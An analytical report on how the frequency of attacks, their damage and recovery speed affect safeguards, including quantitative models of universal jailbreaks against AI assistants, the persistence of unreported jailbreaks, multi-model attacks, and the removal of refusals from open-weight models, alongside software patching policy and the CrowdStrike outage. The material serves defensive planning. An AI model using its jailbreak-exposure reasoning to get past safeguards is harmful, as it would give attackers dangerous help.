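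A universal jailbreak removes most of this extra work at once, so the imaginary developer updates both its filters and its main model every 24 hours. The updates cover jailbreaks that the developer has detected, seen online or bought through a bounty. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the developer fixes each universal jailbreak within a day, a project that needs 100 answers would require 34 jailbreaks. Daily updates are plausible for a filter, but for the main model they would be far quicker than the months that Piet and colleagues describe.

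Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. Because attempts take weeks or months, the risk rises gradually, exceeding the acceptable level after three months in their example. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

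If the promised month starts when the developer identifies the danger, the jailbreak can go unnoticed for at most two months in this example. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. In a jailbreak wave, publicity could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, so the risk might become unacceptable in less than three months.

The safety case also clarifies what partial exposure means for an attacker who can pause and resume. A jailbreak that works only some of the time slows this attacker but doesn't stop them. If some jailbreak works 39% of the time, a project that needs 30 days of access takes about 76 days on average. The delay will deter some attackers but not patient ones. Any open period may be long enough for a harm that needs just a few answers, a case Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

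### Fixes that do more or less than expected

The earlier calculation is too pessimistic because one fix can close a whole class of jailbreaks. If existing fixes already block half of all new jailbreaks, one that works appears every 20 days instead of every 10. With a 5-day repair, the exposed share falls from 39% to 22%, the same as if the developer had halved the repair time. Peng and colleagues' results on altered jailbreaks suggest that retraining on generated variants can achieve some of this reduction.

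A fix can also be incomplete. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique reported for Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that when the classifier fails to block the technique, the answers may lack the detail an attacker needs. Developers can also ban accounts that keep trying, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

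Old jailbreaks may start working again when a developer releases a new model. A separate filter can carry over to the new model, but fixes trained into the old one may not. If there is a release every two months and old jailbreaks work for the first 5 days, the share of time exposed rises from 39% to 44%. Developers can avoid most of this increase by trying every known jailbreak on the new model before release. The older model also needs attention if people continue to use it. OpenAI's biology bounty stopped covering GPT-5.5 on 27 July, so researchers now have less reason to look for its flaws.

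Jailbreaks that nobody reports have a much larger effect. Suppose that one in ten is never noticed and works for six months, while the developer fixes the others in 5 days. A jailbreak then works for 22.5 days on average, and if a new one appears every ten days, at least one is working 89% of the time. Fixing the others in 12 hours instead of 5 days lowers this only to 84%. A secret jailbreak helps fewer people than a public one, so harm may rise less than exposure. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer finds more of these unreported jailbreaks by buying them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

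An attacker may also be able to choose among several models. If four equally useful models each have a working jailbreak 39% of the time, independently of one another, at least one can be jailbroken 86% of the time. In FAR.AI's tests, models differed widely, and a jailbreak for the weakest cost as little as $24, so an attacker would hardly need to wait.

Developers can't repair *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, in this way. AISI points out that they no longer host the model, so they can't patch the copies people already have. If someone finds a universal jailbreak every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that someone will find at least one within a month, and it will then work on those copies for good. Users often don't need a jailbreak, because they can cheaply train the model not to refuse and switch off any separate filter.

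## Which helps most: fewer attacks, smaller damage or faster recovery?

In nearly all the models above, halving the number of attacks helps at least as much as halving the recovery time. Halving the damage from each attack helps more than either if a safeguard fails by dropping too low, but it makes no difference if only the timing of attacks matters. Defenders usually have little control over how often attackers strike, so they may gain more from limiting damage and noticing attacks sooner.

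### What halving each quantity does

| Model and starting case | Outcome | Now | Half as many attacks | Half the damage | Half the recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks exactly every 10 days, 5 days of steady repair | Share of time below full strength | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Logistic recovery, shocks of 0.6 every 2.5 units of time | Low point | collapse | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Recovery proportional to the gap, same shocks | Low point | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
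| δ-shock model, random attacks every 30 days, 3 days to recover | Mean lifetime | 315 days | 1,230 days | 315 days | 615 days |
| Oversight team that gets 9.5 incidents a week and can close 10 | Time to close an incident | 10 working days | 1 day | half a day | half a day |
| Harmful posts removed after 24 hours | Total posts for each original post today | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| A new jailbreak every 10 days, 5 days to fix | Share of time at least one works | 39% | 22% | 39% | 22% |

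For the oversight team, damage means the work each incident causes. For harmful posts, it means the number of follow-ups each one triggers.

Halving the attack frequency often has the same effect as halving the recovery time, because both halve the number of attacks per recovery period. The two differ when the outcome is a length of time, which is twice as long with half the attack frequency as with half the recovery time. For example, the safeguard lasts 1,230 days rather than 615, but an incident takes a day to close rather than half a day.

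Harmful posts don't follow this pattern, because the harm also depends on how fast they spread. In this example, half of a post's direct follow-ups appear within 7.5 minutes, so removing the post after 12 hours instead of 24 prevents very little of the spread.

The models differ most on how much smaller damage helps. In the δ-shock model, a second attack during recovery is fatal whatever its size. In the two models with shocks of 0.6, the safeguard can't be above 0.4 just after a shock, however long it has had to recover. If it needs half its strength at all times, only smaller shocks will prevent failure. If only its average strength matters and it recovers at a rate proportional to its shortfall, halving the attack frequency, the damage or the recovery time cuts the average shortfall from 0.24 to 0.12.

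### Fewer attacks

Attack numbers are hard to keep down for long. Vu and colleagues found that seizing booters, the websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, cut attacks by 20–40% for at most six weeks. In the δ-shock example, a permanent 30% cut would double the safeguard's mean lifetime to about 634 days, but a cut lasting six weeks would add only about three weeks.

Bans and access limits work better if attackers can't easily replace what they lose. In 2016, the largest hacking forum closed its section for booters, and their customers moved to scattered chat channels. When PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, the booters' revenue fell sharply, but they switched to cryptocurrency. British police have asked Google to remove booters from its search results. Booters have now almost disappeared from search engines, according to Vu and colleagues, though this doesn't show how many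 attacks their disappearance prevented.

Defenders can also put fewer systems within attackers' reach. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) recommends connecting fewer machines to the internet and removing outdated ways of logging in. These changes don't depend on attackers giving up, so they may last longer than a takedown.

Pacing the disclosure of flaws is a weaker option. Suppose a researcher has found 100 flaws and the maintainers can fix 10 a week. Whether the researcher reports them all at once or 10 a week, the last fix comes after ten weeks. Pacing helps only if receiving many reports at once would slow the maintainers down, and the researcher should still report the most dangerous flaws first.

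Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so attacks may also come sooner than vendors expect. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable on Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model. The model produced demonstration attacks for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

A temporary halt helps most when a team is close to its limit. The team that gets 9.5 incidents a week and can close 10 needs 40 weeks to clear a burst of 20. If new incidents stop, it needs only two weeks. But if the halt only postpones the activities that cause incidents, 19 more arrive when it ends, and the backlog is almost as large as before. A developer can avoid this by restarting gradually or by using the halt to fix what was causing the incidents. A halt stops the developer's own activities, such as the training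 that OpenAI paused in 2026, but not attacks by outsiders.

### Smaller damage

Adding a second layer of defence can help more than repairing the first one faster. Suppose a chatbot's filter and the model's own refusals each have a working jailbreak 39% of the time, and an attacker has to get past both. If the two layers fail independently, the attacker can succeed 15% of the time. With only one layer, halving the repair time would reduce the figure from 39% to 22%. But if every technique that gets past one layer also gets past the other, the second layer adds no protection.

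Diversity, such as running different operating systems, makes failures more independent but gives attackers more kinds of flaws to exploit. Suppose an organisation splits its machines between two operating systems, which halves the damage from each attack but doubles how often attacks come. In the logistic model, the system collapses under shocks of 0.6 every 2.5 units of time but survives shocks of 0.3 every 1.25 units, with a low point of 0.40. Diversity can therefore help even if it doubles the number of attacks, though in this example it leaves almost no margin.

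Organisations can also limit what one break-in exposes. Microsoft recommends dividing networks into segments and giving administrators separate accounts for administrative work. Repairing a jailbreak quickly can similarly limit how many answers it yields, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

### Faster recovery

Shortening the longest stage of recovery usually saves the most time. If a failure in a filter takes 14 days to detect and 5 days to repair, halving the repair time reduces the total from 19 days to 16.5, while halving the detection time reduces it to 12. Automated detection therefore often helps more than a faster repair team, as long as it doesn't produce too many false alarms.

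A fix prepared in advance speeds up recovery once a problem is detected. If a Windows update causes trouble, Microsoft can use its Known Issue Rollback tool to undo the faulty change and keep the rest of the update. Without it, a customer might have to remove the whole update, which would bring back every flaw it had fixed.

Scheduled renewal limits how long an intruder can go unnoticed, and it works faster with spare machines. In the design that Sousa, Bessani and colleagues describe in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, a full cycle, including the slots reserved for emergency recoveries, takes

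⌈*n*/*k*⌉ · (⌈*f*/*k*⌉ + 1) · *T*_D.

Here *n* is the number of replicas, *k* the number that can recover at once, *f* the number that may be hostile, and *T*_D the time one recovery takes. The brackets mean rounding up. The firewall has four replicas, with *f* = *k* = 1 and a *T*_D of 150 seconds, so a cycle takes 20 minutes. A fifth replica would let two recover at once and cut the cycle to 15 minutes, and a sixth would cut it to 10.

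*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimates what faster software patching would have achieved against real attackers. It covers 352 campaigns run by 86 skilled hacking groups, many known for spying, between 2008 and 2020. It calculates how likely a targeted organisation was to be compromised through five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, depending on when the organisation installed updates.

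| When the organisation updates | Updates over 12 years | Chance of a break-in if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every new version, 1 month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only when a flaw becomes public, 1 month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every new version, 3 months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every new version, 7 months late | 337 | 86–88% |

The ranges are wide because the researchers often knew only the month of an attack. When an update was released in the same month, they calculated the lower figure as if the update came first and the higher figure as if the attack did.

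Patching faster helps, but an organisation that has to wait a month before updating can skip most updates at little extra risk. Updating only for publicly known flaws gave almost the same protection with 12% as many updates. Faster patching also has limits, because fewer than half of the 352 campaigns were known to exploit a software flaw.

### Monthly or continuous patching?

If a vendor releases patches once a month, a finished fix waits about 15 days on average before customers can install it. Releasing twice a month halves the wait. The main reason to bundle patches is that every release needs testing. *Software Security Patch Management* (2020), a review of research on patching, describes this testing as mostly manual.

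A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *F* be the cost of testing and installing one batch, *N* the number of flaws fixed each year, *h* the expected harm from leaving one flaw open for a year, and *T* the time between batches in years. The yearly cost is

*F*/*T* + *N*·*h*·*T*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*F*/(*N*·*h*)).

If the number of equally dangerous flaws grows tenfold, the best patching interval shrinks by a factor of √10, from 30 days to about 9.5. Microsoft's monthly fixes grew about tenfold in 2026, but additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws grew by only 37%. If exploited flaws account for nearly all of the harm, the best interval shrinks only to about 26 days. Larger batches may also take more work to test, which would reduce the benefit of bundling.

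*Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) separates the effect of bundling fixes into periodic releases from the effect of delay. In its model, attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Above a certain level of pressure, they adapt faster than defenders can deploy fixes, so the defenders fall further behind with each release. Omelchenko compares release schedules that all have an average delay of 30 days. Relative to continuous deployment, releasing every two months reduces the pressure defenders can withstand by 17.4%, monthly releases by 5.2% and fortnightly releases by 1.3%. The cases are hypothetical, but they suggest that monthly bundling does little harm beyond the delay it causes.

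Bundling can do much more harm if a large backlog slows people down, as in the ecological model of large, rare harvests. The oversight team in the earlier example slows down once it has more than 10 incidents pending. If 8 arrive each week, it copes indefinitely. If the same work arrives in batches of 16 every two weeks, it still copes, with a peak of about 21 pending. If the work arrives in batches of 32 every four weeks, the team falls behind after the second batch and comes to a standstill when the fourth arrives.

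Patching teams may avoid this because one update can fix hundreds of flaws. In Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), Todd Schell of Ivanti, which sells patching software, reports that the number of published flaws is up 114% on all of 2025, while the number of patches in Ivanti's catalogue is up only 22%. Because fixes are bundled, the number of installations has grown much more slowly than the number of flaws.

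A larger batch is also more likely to contain a faulty fix. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important. A batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of doing so, and a batch of 1,000 nearly 10%. When Microsoft released 570 fixes in July 2026, Krebs on Security suggested that home users might wait a few days before installing them, because a batch that large was probably riskier than usual.

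Software makers are moving towards a mix of the two approaches. Microsoft is keeping its monthly schedule for software that customers run themselves, but expects to release more urgent fixes in between. It updates its cloud services continuously. Neowin's *Microsoft making much needed change to Windows 11, 10 Patch Tuesday* reports that the company is also moving some updates to its Defender security software out of the monthly bundle. Adobe now publishes security fixes twice a month, and Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle are also publishing them more often.

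### Government deadlines in 2026

US government rules now require agencies to patch the worst flaws faster but let them delay the rest. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that gives civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious cases. They can fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The three-day limit covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting on publicly exposed systems, if the attack can be automated or gives full control. For other flaws, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026).

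Letting agencies delay some fixes matters as much as setting a short deadline for others. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop. This is more realistic than requiring agencies to fix everything quickly, although three days is still far below the median of 43 days that organisations in Verizon's data took to fix an exploited flaw on every machine.

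The directive also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether an intruder broke in before the patch, since a patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove the intruder (CISA, 2026).

Agencies must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. On the same day, new rules take effect for cloud companies certified by FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Most of these companies scan monthly, which FedRAMP (2026) considers insufficient. If a company scans every 30 days, a new flaw goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, five times the shortest deadline. Companies that don't comply by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

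CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

### The CrowdStrike update

A fast repair can itself be a shock. The security company CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. To keep up with new attack methods, CrowdStrike can send the software detection rules without changing the program. On 19 July 2024, one set of these rules crashed more than eight million computers worldwide.

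CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that expected 21 values, when the program supplied only 20. The error didn't surface in CrowdStrike's tests or first few releases because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the rules released on 19 July looked for a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had built an automatic check for such rules, but the check assumed that all 21 values would be present.

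CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. About 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules and releases it in stages, starting with a small group of machines and watching for problems before moving to a larger one. It has also given customers more control over when they receive new rules and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its data.

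Releasing an update in stages delays it only slightly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of eight million. An hour is short compared with the days or weeks organisations usually take to patch. Sending the update to everyone at once was therefore a bigger mistake than sending it quickly.

Some faults take too long to appear for staging to catch them. Help Net Security reports that an outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 affected about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers. Microsoft traced it to a July update whose fault appeared only under a heavier load than in testing, so a few more days of testing at the original load would not have found it.

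### Error budgets

*Site reliability engineering*, a way of running large online services that began at Google, uses an *error budget* to decide when to slow down. This is the amount of failure the team agrees to accept over a given period. If the service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, developers release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

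Each of a defender's three options can make the budget last longer. If each faulty release takes the service down for all users for 10 minutes, the budget allows four a month. If the team recovers in 5 minutes, it allows eight. If each faulty release reaches only 10% of users and the budget counts failed requests, it allows 43 failures of 10 minutes each. A team that recovers slowly uses up its budget sooner and has to make changes less often, so under this rule the pace of change depends on the speed of recovery.

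The team agrees on the rule before anything goes wrong, so managers don't have to decide during a crisis whether a planned release is worth the risk. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance on how many flawed training tasks would trigger a halt like Anthropic's in April 2026.

An error budget limits only the total amount of failure, so it treats one 40-minute outage the same as 40 one-minute outages. That suits a website better than a safeguard that a single severe failure can destroy. The budget also leaves out failures that nobody notices. Because the rule exempts security fixes, it would probably not have stopped an update like CrowdStrike's. Urgent fixes therefore need their own limits, such as staged release.

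### Is spare capacity wasteful?

Fast recovery requires people and machines with spare capacity, which can look like waste. But near full load, adding a little capacity shortens recovery a lot. The team that gets 9.5 incidents a week and can close 10 takes two weeks on average to close one. With 5% more capacity, it could close 10.5 a week, and the average would fall to one week. With 20% more, the average would fall to two working days.

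Giving more work to a team with idle time can greatly lengthen delays. Suppose a manager sees that a team is busy only 80% of the time and raises its load from 8 incidents a week to 9.5. The team closes 19% more incidents, but each takes four times as long to close. The extra output is visible at once, while the longer delays may do no obvious harm until a serious incident has to wait in the queue.

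These delays come from irregular arrivals and workloads, so spare capacity helps most where attacks come in bursts and least for routine work that staff can schedule.

Between bursts, spare staff can do work that can wait, such as installing the low-risk patches that CISA lets agencies postpone, and drop it when an urgent incident arrives. But if urgent work keeps coming, the postponed work may never get done. Repenning and colleagues found that companies fell into firefighting this way, so a team needs enough spare time to finish the postponed work as well.
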